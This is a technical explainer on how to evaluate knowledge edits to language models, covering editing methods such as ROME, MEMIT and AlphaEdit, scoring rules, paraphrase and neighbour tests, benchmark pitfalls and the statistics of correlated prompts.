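# How to test a language model after a knowledge edit: paraphrases, contrast sets, unrelated facts and downstream tasks

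## What does a knowledge edit change, and what do the standard scores measure?

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained language model, meant to replace its answer about one fact and leave its other answers alone. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. A good edit would correct the answer to that question and to "Who is the UK PM?", but would not change the answer to a question about Lionel Messi's team. The questions whose right answer changes because of an edit make up its edit scope. Testing an edit means checking whether the model gives the new answer throughout that scope and whether any of its answers outside it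 changed.

Retraining a large model for every correction is far too expensive. Continuing its training on the one corrected sentence takes much less compute, but the model then tends to overfit. It learns the sentence but misses rewordings of it and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Another option is to leave the weights alone and state the new fact in the prompt. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tried an editor that puts the new facts in front of every question. On GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, it beat both of the weight-training methods they tested in seven of nine comparisons. However, a prompt holds only so many facts, so a long list of corrections needs a retrieval system to pick the relevant ones. An edit to the weights takes up no space in the prompt and is included in every copy of the model.

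### A running example

CounterFact, one of the two standard test sets, contains an edit that changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model cannot have learned it in training. The edit prompt below (the wording used to make the edit) follows *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The other three prompts are illustrations.

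| Kind of prompt | Wording | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is | English (the target answer) |
| Paraphrase | Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of | English |
| Neighbour prompt | The mother language of Jean Gabin is | French |
| Unrelated question | The Space Needle is in the city of | Seattle |

A neighbour prompt is about another subject with the same relation and original answer as the edited fact. Jean Gabin was also a native speaker of French, so an edit that affects other facts will probably change the model's answers about him before it changes those about the Space Needle.

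### Four families of methods

The simplest method is constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the new statement with a cap on how far any weight may move. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it as a baseline in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, training a single layer and clamping each weight to within a small distance of its starting value at every step. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), fine-tuning without the cap made the new answer more likely than the old one on 87.9% of paraphrases, but kept the right answer more likely than the new one on only 40.4% of neighbour prompts. With the cap, the paraphrase figure fell to 48.7% and the neighbour figure rose to 70.3%.

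MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks to edit a model. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight. MEND's networks take that gradient as input and return an improved weight change. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, the gradient has *d*² entries, too many to feed to a network, but for a single example it factors into two vectors of length *d*, and MEND works on those. During training, the loss rewards the target answer on a paraphrase and penalises any shift in the model's predictions on a random unrelated input. MEND is therefore trained on the criteria that researchers later use to judge its edits. Once trained, it makes an edit in a single forward and backward pass. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) still includes MEND among the editors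 under test.

Locate-then-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where a transformer stores facts, and change only the weights there. ROME, from the same paper as the fine-tuning baseline, writes one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and inserts thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a step that protects other facts from the change. Liu and colleagues describe this family of methods as dominant.

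The fourth family adds memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps its edits in an external store and retrieves them for relevant questions, while WISE puts them in auxiliary parameters. Both need a mechanism to determine whether a stored edit applies to each question, so a paraphrase test largely tests that mechanism. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* objects that auxiliary parameters accumulate new facts without discarding old ones, so the model keeps growing.

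### The locate-then-edit objective

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, and the last weight matrix in that block, *W*, turns an input vector *k* into an output vector *Wk*. Locate-then-edit methods treat this matrix as a lookup table. The input is a key that encodes a subject, such as Danielle Darrieux, and the output is a value that encodes what the model recalls about her. To edit a fact is to make the same key return a different value. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the objective that most of these methods share as

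$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where Δ is the change to the weights. The sum over *i* covers the *n* edited facts and shrinks as each key *k<sub>i</sub>* comes to produce its new value *m<sub>i</sub>*. The sum over *j* covers *u* other keys, sampled from general text such as Wikipedia, and grows with any change in what those keys return. The number λ sets the price of disturbing them. The problem has an exact solution, so the weight change itself needs no training loop:

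$$\Delta^* = (M_I - WK_I)K_I^{\top}\left(K_IK_I^{\top} + \lambda K_JK_J^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here the columns of *K<sub>I</sub>* are the edited keys, the columns of *M<sub>I</sub>* are their new values, and the columns of *K<sub>J</sub>* are the sampled keys. *M<sub>I</sub>* − *WK<sub>I</sub>* is the difference between the values the edit requires and those the old weights return.

Gradient descent finds the new value *m*. With the weights frozen, it adjusts the vector at the chosen position until the model completes the edit prompt with "English", even when random text precedes it. This process optimises for the prompt's exact wording, which is one reason why success on the edit prompt or similar prompts overstates what the edit achieved.

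The methods in this family differ mainly in how they treat the two sums. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the edited key to return its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error, a looser condition that lets it solve for a whole batch in one step. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that raising MEMIT's λ steadily improved the results on neighbour prompts but lowered edit and paraphrase success; they settled on 15,000.

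*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a restriction. It projects the weight change onto directions that the sampled keys hardly use, so those keys return what they did before, to within a small numerical tolerance. The method was tested with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), using sequential editing, in which edits are applied one after another to the same model. The right answer was still ahead on 67.9% of neighbour prompts, against 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% in the unedited model. AlphaEdit did best of the methods compared but still scored over 20 points below the unedited model, probably because the proof covers only the sampled keys, and a key such as Jean Gabin's may not resemble them closely enough to be protected.

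### Why the last token of the subject's name?

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. An editing method must use one token's vector as the key. ROME and its successors use the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Darrieux".

The choice is based on an experiment called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then ran the noisy input again, each time restoring one internal vector to its value without the noise. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer (layer 15) recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect ran through the feed-forward blocks and little through attention, the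 mechanism that moves information between tokens.

GPT models read from left to right, so the whole name is first available at its last token. The researchers propose that the middle layers then look up what the model associates with the name, and that attention in the later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. In some cases an earlier token was decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame" in "Madame de Montesson".

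This choice affects which errors a tester should expect. ROME and MEMIT compute the key by running the subject's name through the model after various random snippets of text and averaging the results, so the key represents the subject and almost nothing about the question. Any sentence that mentions Danielle Darrieux should therefore produce roughly the same key and retrieve the altered value, whether it concerns her language or her films.

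### The three scores

*G* is the model before the edit and *G′* is the model after it. For edit *i* of *N*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the edit prompt, *o<sub>i</sub>*\* is the target answer, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the set of paraphrases and *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the set of questions outside the edit scope. The bracket **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Edit success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[G'(p_i)=o_i^*\right]$$

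$$\text{Paraphrase success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\mathbf{1}\left[G'(p)=o_i^*\right]$$

$$\text{Preservation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q\in Q_i}\mathbf{1}\left[G'(q)=G(q)\right]$$

If the edited model answers "English" to the edit prompt and to one of two paraphrases, and still answers "French" for nine of ten French neighbours, the Darrieux edit contributes 1, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three scores. Published preservation scores usually use the dataset's recorded answer instead of *G*(*q*), so they count answers the model already had wrong as damage from the edit. None of the three scores covers facts that follow logically from the edited one, but ripple tests do.

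Papers use different names for these scores. Edit success is also called efficacy or reliability, paraphrase success is called generalization, and preservation is called locality or specificity. Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" for an average over the edit prompt and its paraphrases, so their figures are not directly comparable with most later ones. Many papers also report an overall score, the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. In the ROME experiments, unconstrained fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100% on edit prompts, 96.6% on paraphrases and 10.3% on neighbours. The harmonic mean of those figures is 25.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 69%.

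The two standard datasets fill in these formulas differently. zsRE is a set of questions with true answers. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the target answer 1958, and the paraphrase "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" To test preservation, it also includes one question drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, in this case about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Because the target answers are true, a model may already give some of them before it is edited, as GPT-J did on 26.4% of edit prompts.

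Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false target to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two paraphrases and ten neighbour prompts about other organisations based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues found the neighbours by searching WikiData for subjects that share the relation and the answer. They expected these subjects to lie close to the edited one inside the model, so that an edit would damage facts about them first. The paraphrases often follow an irrelevant sentence. Each record also has prompts for longer passages, which test whether the edited model still writes fluently. Because CounterFact's preservation score uses neighbours while zsRE's uses random facts, the two scores are not comparable, even for the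 same editor on the same model.

### When has the model given an answer?

All three formulas need a rule for deciding what the model answered. CounterFact compares the probabilities of two candidates, "English" and "French", after the prompt. An edit prompt or a paraphrase counts as a success if "English" is more probable, and a neighbour prompt counts as a success if "French" is. Neither answer has to be likely, so a badly damaged model can pass. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits and measured 99.4% edit success by this rule, although the model's generated text had become much more repetitive, with their measure of variety in word sequences falling from 622 to 294.

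zsRE uses teacher forcing. The scorer feeds the model the prompt together with the correct answer, and checks at each answer token whether the model ranks the correct token first, given the correct tokens before it. Some papers give partial credit, so that three right tokens out of four earn 0.75, while others require every token. The difference matters, because the early tokens of an answer often give away the rest: after "Massachusetts", a model will readily supply "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues scored an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE preservation questions to which its own answers disagreed with the dataset's. It got 37.6% of the tokens right and 0.0% of the complete answers.

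In free generation, the model writes its own answer from the prompt until it stops or, in many tests, reaches a set length. This is closest to how people use a model, but a person or program then has to check the answer. Most benchmarks search the text for the target string. Pohl and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the model named the Italian Parliament and, three sentences later, mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The search found the target, "Rome", and counted the answer as correct.

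The rules can easily disagree on the Darrieux edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited model's probabilities for the next token after the edit prompt are 0.30 for "the", 0.20 for "English" and 0.15 for "French". The two-candidate comparison records a success because "English" is more probable than "French". Teacher forcing records a failure because "the" ranks first. In free generation, the model begins with "the" and might continue "the French language, though she made several films in English". A string search would pass that answer, but a human reader would fail it. The model might equally write "the English language", in which case teacher forcing has scored a good edit as a failure.

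Pohl and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They applied edits to GPT-J in batches of 16 and scored 2,048 CounterFact records by each rule. For free generation, the model produced 20 tokens of text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

| Method | Two candidates | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
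| All new facts in the prompt | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under the two-candidate rule, third under free generation and last under teacher forcing. The unedited model scores 0.614, presumably because the accuracies combine prompts that test the edit with neighbour prompts, most of which the unedited model should get right. On GPT-2 XL, too, MEMIT ranks first only under the two-candidate rule, so a success rate quoted without its scoring rule is not enough to rank two editors.

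## Why do prompts close to the edit prompt overstate success?

Published edit success is often above 95%, but most of the prompts behind such figures are near-duplicates, which share most of their words or structure with the edit prompt. Results on near-duplicates can mislead in three ways. The edit may be overfitted to one wording, and lenient scoring may give the model part of the answer. Both problems push the average up. A tester may also count ten similar prompts about one edit as ten pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than one, which doesn't change the average but makes it look much more precise than it is.

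### The edit fits one wording

Most methods that change weights optimise for the wording of the edit prompt. A model could meet that objective by learning that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, or just by producing "English" whenever her name appears. Near-duplicate prompts can't distinguish the two cases, because "English" is the right answer to all of them.

A question about Darrieux with a different right answer can separate them. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in EVOKE, a test set of 1,489 edits. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The paraphrase is "Spike Hughes is native to". The other three prompts, for which "Philadelphia" is a wrong answer, ask for his profession (musician), Max Mosley's origin (London), and a famous food of the city Hughes comes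 from (cheesesteaks). The food question is multi-hop because it needs both the edited fact and a second fact about Philadelphia.

The table gives results for GPT-J, in percent. LTI, a constraint that Zhang and colleagues propose, pushes the edited model to process the edit prompt as an unedited model does when it has the new fact in its prompt.

| Test | No edit | ROME | MEMIT | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
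| Paraphrases: target more probable than old answer | 15.5 | 99.3 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Multi-hop: average probability of the target | 0.3 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| Multi-hop: right answer more probable than target | 94.2 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| Other facts about the subject: right answer more probable than target | 80.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 28.4 |
| Same relation, other subjects: right answer more probable than target | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 81.9 |

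After a ROME edit, GPT-J passes almost every paraphrase. But on more than 90% of other questions about the same subject, it gives the edit's target a higher probability than the right answer. An example of this error would be ranking "Philadelphia" above "musician" as Hughes's profession. ROME makes the error likely because its key is based on the subject. Other subjects are affected much less, so neighbour prompts would not reveal the problem either. Llama-2-7B shows a milder version of the same pattern. On multi-hop questions, the target's average probability rises from 1.8% to 21.7% with ROME and to 30.5% with MEMIT.

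The edits carried over to some extent. ROME raised the average probability of the right multi-hop answer in GPT-J from 5.2% to 18.0%, but it raised the probability of the edit's target far more. These figures are also probabilities, so they don't measure what the model would write.

A worse edit can score higher on paraphrases. ROME beats ROME with LTI on paraphrases by three percentage points, but LTI doubles the share of multi-hop questions on which the right answer is ahead. When Zhang and colleagues had MEMIT fit five paraphrases of the new fact instead of its usual prompts, it did worse than plain MEMIT on every task except paraphrases. Adding five unrelated facts about the same subject helped on all four overfitting tasks. A developer who tunes a method on paraphrase success alone could therefore end up with more overfitting. Contrast sets, which include negations of the edited fact,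 guard against this because most of their right answers differ from the target.

An edited model can also fail in the opposite way, by answering the edit prompt with the target but returning to the old answer when the context changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They put a short text in front of a prompt that the edited model normally answers with the target. The text is a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that mentions the old fact. For the Darrieux edit, the version with a question would keep the edit prompt word for word: "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux? The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is".

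The tests covered seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and six of them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On Llama-3 with CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit reached 100% edit success and 83.9% paraphrase success, but the model went back to the old answer on 72.5% of the prompts that began with a Wikipedia summary. This reversion rate was 70.3% for PMET (another locate-then-edit method), 55.0% for ROME and 52.7% for MEMIT. A leading question caused fewer reversions, between 29% and 40% depending on the method. With MEMIT and a Wikipedia summary, the larger Qwen model reverted on 74.2% of prompts, compared with 34.5% for the smaller one.

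Xie and colleagues built the test from prompts that had already made a model revert after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages are failure rates on prompts known to cause at least one of those methods to fail, not shares of all edits. That selection should raise the failure rates of ROME, MEMIT and MEND in particular. The selection did not use AlphaEdit or PMET, yet their edits still reverted more often on Llama-3 when the prompt began with a summary or a repetition.

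All these prefixes also point to the old answer, and most contain it, so the model may be copying from the prompt instead of recalling the old fact from its weights. The researchers traced part of the effect to a few attention heads (units within an attention layer) in the later layers. Switching off those heads in the ROME-edited Llama-3 cut the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6%, but this does not show whether the heads were copying or recalling. Either way, a user who mentions the old fact while asking about it gets the old answer back.

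### The scoring gives away part of the answer

Even without overfitting, an edit's score can overstate its success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the reported success depends on the scoring. To test whether editing can correct mistakes that a model really makes, they built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). One record contains the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the target answer "Horacio Coppola" and the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases.

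The researchers edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. On QAEdit, they used only questions that the model had answered wrongly, so an unedited model would score zero under ordinary question answering. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model, and they made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. They tested six methods: FT-M (a form of constrained fine-tuning), MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. MEND does not run on Llama-3-8b, so there were 17 combinations of method and model.

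They scored every edit in two ways. The editing-style evaluation uses the bare question and teacher forcing, cuts the output at the length of the target, and counts the share of matching tokens. The ordinary evaluation puts an instruction in front of the question and lets the model write freely until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether the answer is correct. The averages over the 17 combinations, in percent, were:

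| Dataset | Edit success, editing-style | Edit success, ordinary | Paraphrase success, editing-style | Paraphrase success, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

In the paper's headline comparison of about 96% against 38.5%, the lower figure is the average of the six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. Edit success also fell by at least 41 points on the two older datasets, so the new questions cannot be the main reason for the drop. The drop varied widely between methods. On Llama-3-8b and QAEdit, ROME fell from 98.7% to 69.1%, while GRACE fell from 99.9% to 1.8%.

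#### Which part of the scoring matters most?

Using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions, Yang and colleagues changed the editing-style evaluation one element at a time until it matched the ordinary one. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it, and the figures are edit success in percent.

| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing-style evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
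| Add a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The instruction was only "Please answer the question:", followed by the question in a question-and-answer layout. Adding it lowered the scores of four of the methods by 5 to 7 points. GRACE's score fell by almost 59 points, probably because it retrieves a stored edit only for inputs very close to the original, so a few extra words can prevent a match.

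Under free generation, ROME's score fell by 8 points and WISE's by almost 25, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Replacing token matching with a judge lowered scores by between 3 and 11 points, because half-right names no longer earned partial credit.

Of the changes to the test, letting the model stop on its own lowered scores the most for every method except GRACE, whose score was already close to zero. FT-M, ROME and MEMIT lost between 17 and 23 points, and WISE lost 37. Cutting the output at the length of the target hides whatever the model writes next. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model began with the target, "April 1st", and went on to say that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

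The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, letting the model stop naturally lowered FT-M from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instruction therefore lowers scores by a few points early in the sequence, but later in the sequence it helps the model finish its answer. Every method except GRACE scored higher in the end with the instruction than without it.

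Some of the drop in success under natural stopping occurs because the model learned the fact but didn't stop after stating it. Another edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. The judge was instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect, and the researchers don't report how many there were. Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b are also base models, without chat training, and base models often keep going after an answer even when nobody has edited them. However, Llama-2-7b-chat, which has had chat training, did no better on average. It makes sense to record separately, for each prompt, whether the first answer is right and whether the model then stops without contradicting or repeating it.

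#### Why do zsRE and CounterFact disagree about paraphrases?

In the editing-style evaluation, paraphrase success averages 79% on zsRE and 41% on CounterFact. The wording explains some of this gap, because zsRE only rewords the question, whereas CounterFact often puts an irrelevant sentence first. For example, one paraphrase of "Leonardo Balada found employment in" mentions an army training camp near Asahan before continuing "Leonardo Balada worked in". The gap doesn't show that more distant wording by itself halves the success rate.

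But the gap shrinks from 39 points to 12 under the ordinary evaluation, so most of it seems to come from the scoring. GRACE should behave much like an unedited model on paraphrases, because it rarely recognises them and it left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged in the single-edit tests. Yet its editing-style score on zsRE paraphrases is between 26% and 35%, compared with only about 3% under the ordinary evaluation. On CounterFact, its editing-style score is between 1% and 11%. Teacher forcing thus appears to add roughly 30 points on zsRE for tokens that a model can predict without the edit, and far fewer on CounterFact.

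On CounterFact paraphrases, five of the 17 combinations scored higher under the ordinary evaluation than under the editing-style one, including ROME on Llama-3-8b (49.1% against 42.2%). This is probably because teacher forcing marks a correct completion wrong if it begins with a different word from the target, as it would with "the English language" for the Darrieux edit.

#### What happens after 1,000 edits?

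All the results so far come from models with a single edit. Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to each model, one after another, and then tested all the edits. Under the ordinary evaluation, edit success averaged 9.3%. They describe this as the average without FT-M, but it matches their table only if FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

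FT-M led, but the model lost most of its other knowledge, with preservation at 20.4% on Mistral-7b, 7.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.4% on Llama-3-8b. GRACE kept preservation at 100% but had an edit success of about 2%. The scoring still made a large difference. WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat scored 80.2% in the editing-style evaluation and 19.5% in the ordinary one. The scoring made little difference for ROME and MEMIT, since both were below 12% even in the more lenient editing-style evaluation.

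Success stayed below 30% for every method in every setting, even when the edits were sent in larger batches. MEMIT did best on Llama-3-8b with all 1,000 edits in one batch. In a smaller run of five batches with 20 edits each, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added. A test run right after each edit would have missed that drop.

#### Free generation needs a reliable judge

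Pohl and colleagues checked string search against human judgement on 200 test cases, using text from GPT-J. They drew 150 of these from cases where at least one editor's first match came in the second half of a 64-token answer, because they expected false matches there. String search missed few correct answers once the model had written at least 10 tokens, but beyond about 30 tokens it increasingly counted wrong answers as correct.

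The search can also be right by accident. When asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries, a model answered "Lithium". The search missed this because the expected string had a lowercase *l*, but it still passed the answer because "lithium" appeared later in a sentence about salts.

A language model can be a worse judge of answers than string search. With answers of 24 tokens, string search agreed with the human raters in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed in 90% to 96%, but Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed in only 63% to 76%. Anyone who uses a judge model should first compare its ratings with human ratings on a sample of answers.

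These errors can change which method wins, on MQuAKE as well as CounterFact. MQuAKE's questions combine several facts, at least one of them edited. Under teacher forcing on GPT-2 XL, the editor that puts all new facts in the prompt scored 33.4%, and the one that retrieves a few of them scored 31.8%. Under string search, they scored 20.8% and 32.5%. Such a reversal may be misleading, since in the hand-rated GPT-J answers, the retrieval editor gained from longer answers largely because they contained more false matches.

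On RippleEdits, a set of ripple tests, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% when answers were scored by string search, higher than all four editors. The set includes questions that check for forgotten facts, which an unedited model passes by design. Under teacher forcing, the unedited model came last. An editor's score therefore means little without the unedited model's score from the same procedure.

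#### Do short answers predict longer ones?

Nearly all the tests above examine a few words of output, but people often ask a model for several paragraphs. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write one passage about the subject of the edit and another about something closely related to it. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the related passage is about the Champ de Mars, the park next to the tower. Raters then scored, on a seven-point scale, how well the passages reflected the edit, kept other facts right and avoided contradictions.

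On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME raised the score for reflecting the edit in the passage about the subject from 2.2 to 5.4, but lowered the score for keeping other facts right from 3.5 to 1.9. MEMIT's results were almost identical. In some passages, the overfitting seen in the EVOKE tests spread through the whole text. After a ROME edit about the composer Benedetto Marcello, the model called him a jazz musician and gave his parents the surname Jazz. Another edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did.

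The usual short-answer scores hardly predicted the quality of longer passages. Their correlations with how well a passage reflected the edit were between 0.10 and 0.17, and with its factual and internal consistency between −0.08 and 0.05. Noisy ratings may partly explain why these correlations are so weak. Most ratings came from a small language model trained partly on GPT-4's ratings. The human check covered 12 CounterFact edits, and the raters agreed only modestly (about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Rosati and colleagues give good reason to read some longer outputs after an edit, but their correlations are rough estimates.

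### Ten similar prompts are not ten independent results

Suppose a tester makes 100 edits, asks 10 prompts about each, and finds that the model passes 900 of the 1,000. If those results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. But results for prompts about the same edit tend to be alike. If the model gives "English" for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", it will very probably also give it for "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", so the second result adds little information.

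The loss of information follows from the variance of an average. There are *N* edits with *m* prompts each, and every result is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, with variance σ². Two results from the same edit have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². Results from different edits are assumed to be uncorrelated. The variance of the average adds up all *Nm* variances and, for each edit, the covariances of its *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of prompts:

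$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{(Nm)^2}\left[Nm\,\sigma^2 + Nm(m-1)\rho\,\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{Nm}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent results would have a variance of σ²/(*Nm*). The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ is called the design effect, a term from survey research, where ten interviews in one household raise the same difficulty. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry the same information:

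$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, an illustrative value for near-duplicates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 1,000 results are then equivalent to about 122 independent results, and the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The test could no longer distinguish a method with 90% success from one with 87%.

More prompts of the same kind would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *N*/ρ, which is 125 here, so even 100 prompts per edit would only raise it from 122 to just under 125. More edits help much more, as the possible ways of spending 1,000 prompts show (again with ρ = 0.8):

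| Edits | Prompts per edit | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 200 | 5 | 4.2 | 238 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.2 | 122 |
| 20 | 50 | 40.2 | 25 |

Testing each edit with several prompts is still better than using one, because a single prompt cannot show whether the edit works across its scope. Varied prompts test that scope and also raise the effective sample size. If more distant paraphrases bring ρ down to 0.2, the same 100 edits with 10 prompts each have an effective sample size of 357. The same calculation applies to preservation, since CounterFact has ten neighbour prompts per record and 100 records therefore produce the 1,000 results in the example.

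A tester can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the results within each edit and treating the *N* averages as the data. The standard error of the overall score is the standard deviation of these averages divided by √*N*, whatever the correlation within edits. In the example, the 100 averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the standard error is 0.027 and the margin of error is again 5.3 points. A paired test of the model before and after an edit should group the prompts by edit in the same way.

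The assumption that different edits are uncorrelated can also fail. CounterFact's prompts come from templates, so edits of the same relation share much of their wording and may share its quirks. Sequential editing applies all the edits to one set of weights, so they fail together if the model collapses. A run of 1,000 sequential edits is then closer to one observation than to 1,000, and measuring how often such a run collapses requires repeating it with different edits in a different order.

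## How are paraphrase tests built and checked?

Every prompt in a paraphrase test must be about the same fact as the edit prompt and have the same right answer. Within that limit, a tester can change the words, the syntax, the position or version of the subject's name, the form (a question or an unfinished statement), the surrounding text and the language.

Some rewordings change too much to count as paraphrases. A reversed prompt asks for the subject instead of the answer, and Meng and colleagues note that ROME would need a second edit to change the reversed statement. Replacing "Danielle Darrieux" with a description of her, such as the star of a particular film, makes the answer depend on a second fact, so the prompt becomes a ripple test. Liu and colleagues also present edited facts as true-or-false questions. These test the same fact, but the right answer is "true" instead of "English",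 so the results need a separate score.

The relation must also allow only one right answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of countries that border Albania. BERT-large, an early language model that fills in a missing word, answered Greece to one wording and Kosovo to another, and both are correct. For this reason, *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) measures consistency only on relations with a single correct answer.

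### Where do the paraphrases come from?

CounterFact's paraphrases come from ParaRel, a collection of sentence templates by Elazar and colleagues. ParaRel has 328 templates, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", covering 38 relations with 2 to 20 templates each. The researchers began with one existing template per relation and added the correct ones from an automatically built collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that linked known subjects and answers, and wrote further templates themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any template they could not agree on. As a check, graduate students judged 156 pairs of sentences that were meant to be paraphrases and 61 that were not. After a chance to correct careless mistakes, the students agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrase pairs and 98.3% of the others.

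Templates save work because any subject fits into them, but CounterFact builds an average of 645 records per relation from the same few wordings. Some templates are also only loosely equivalent. ParaRel pairs "[X] was born in [Y]" with "[X] is native to [Y]", although people are not always native to the city of their birth.

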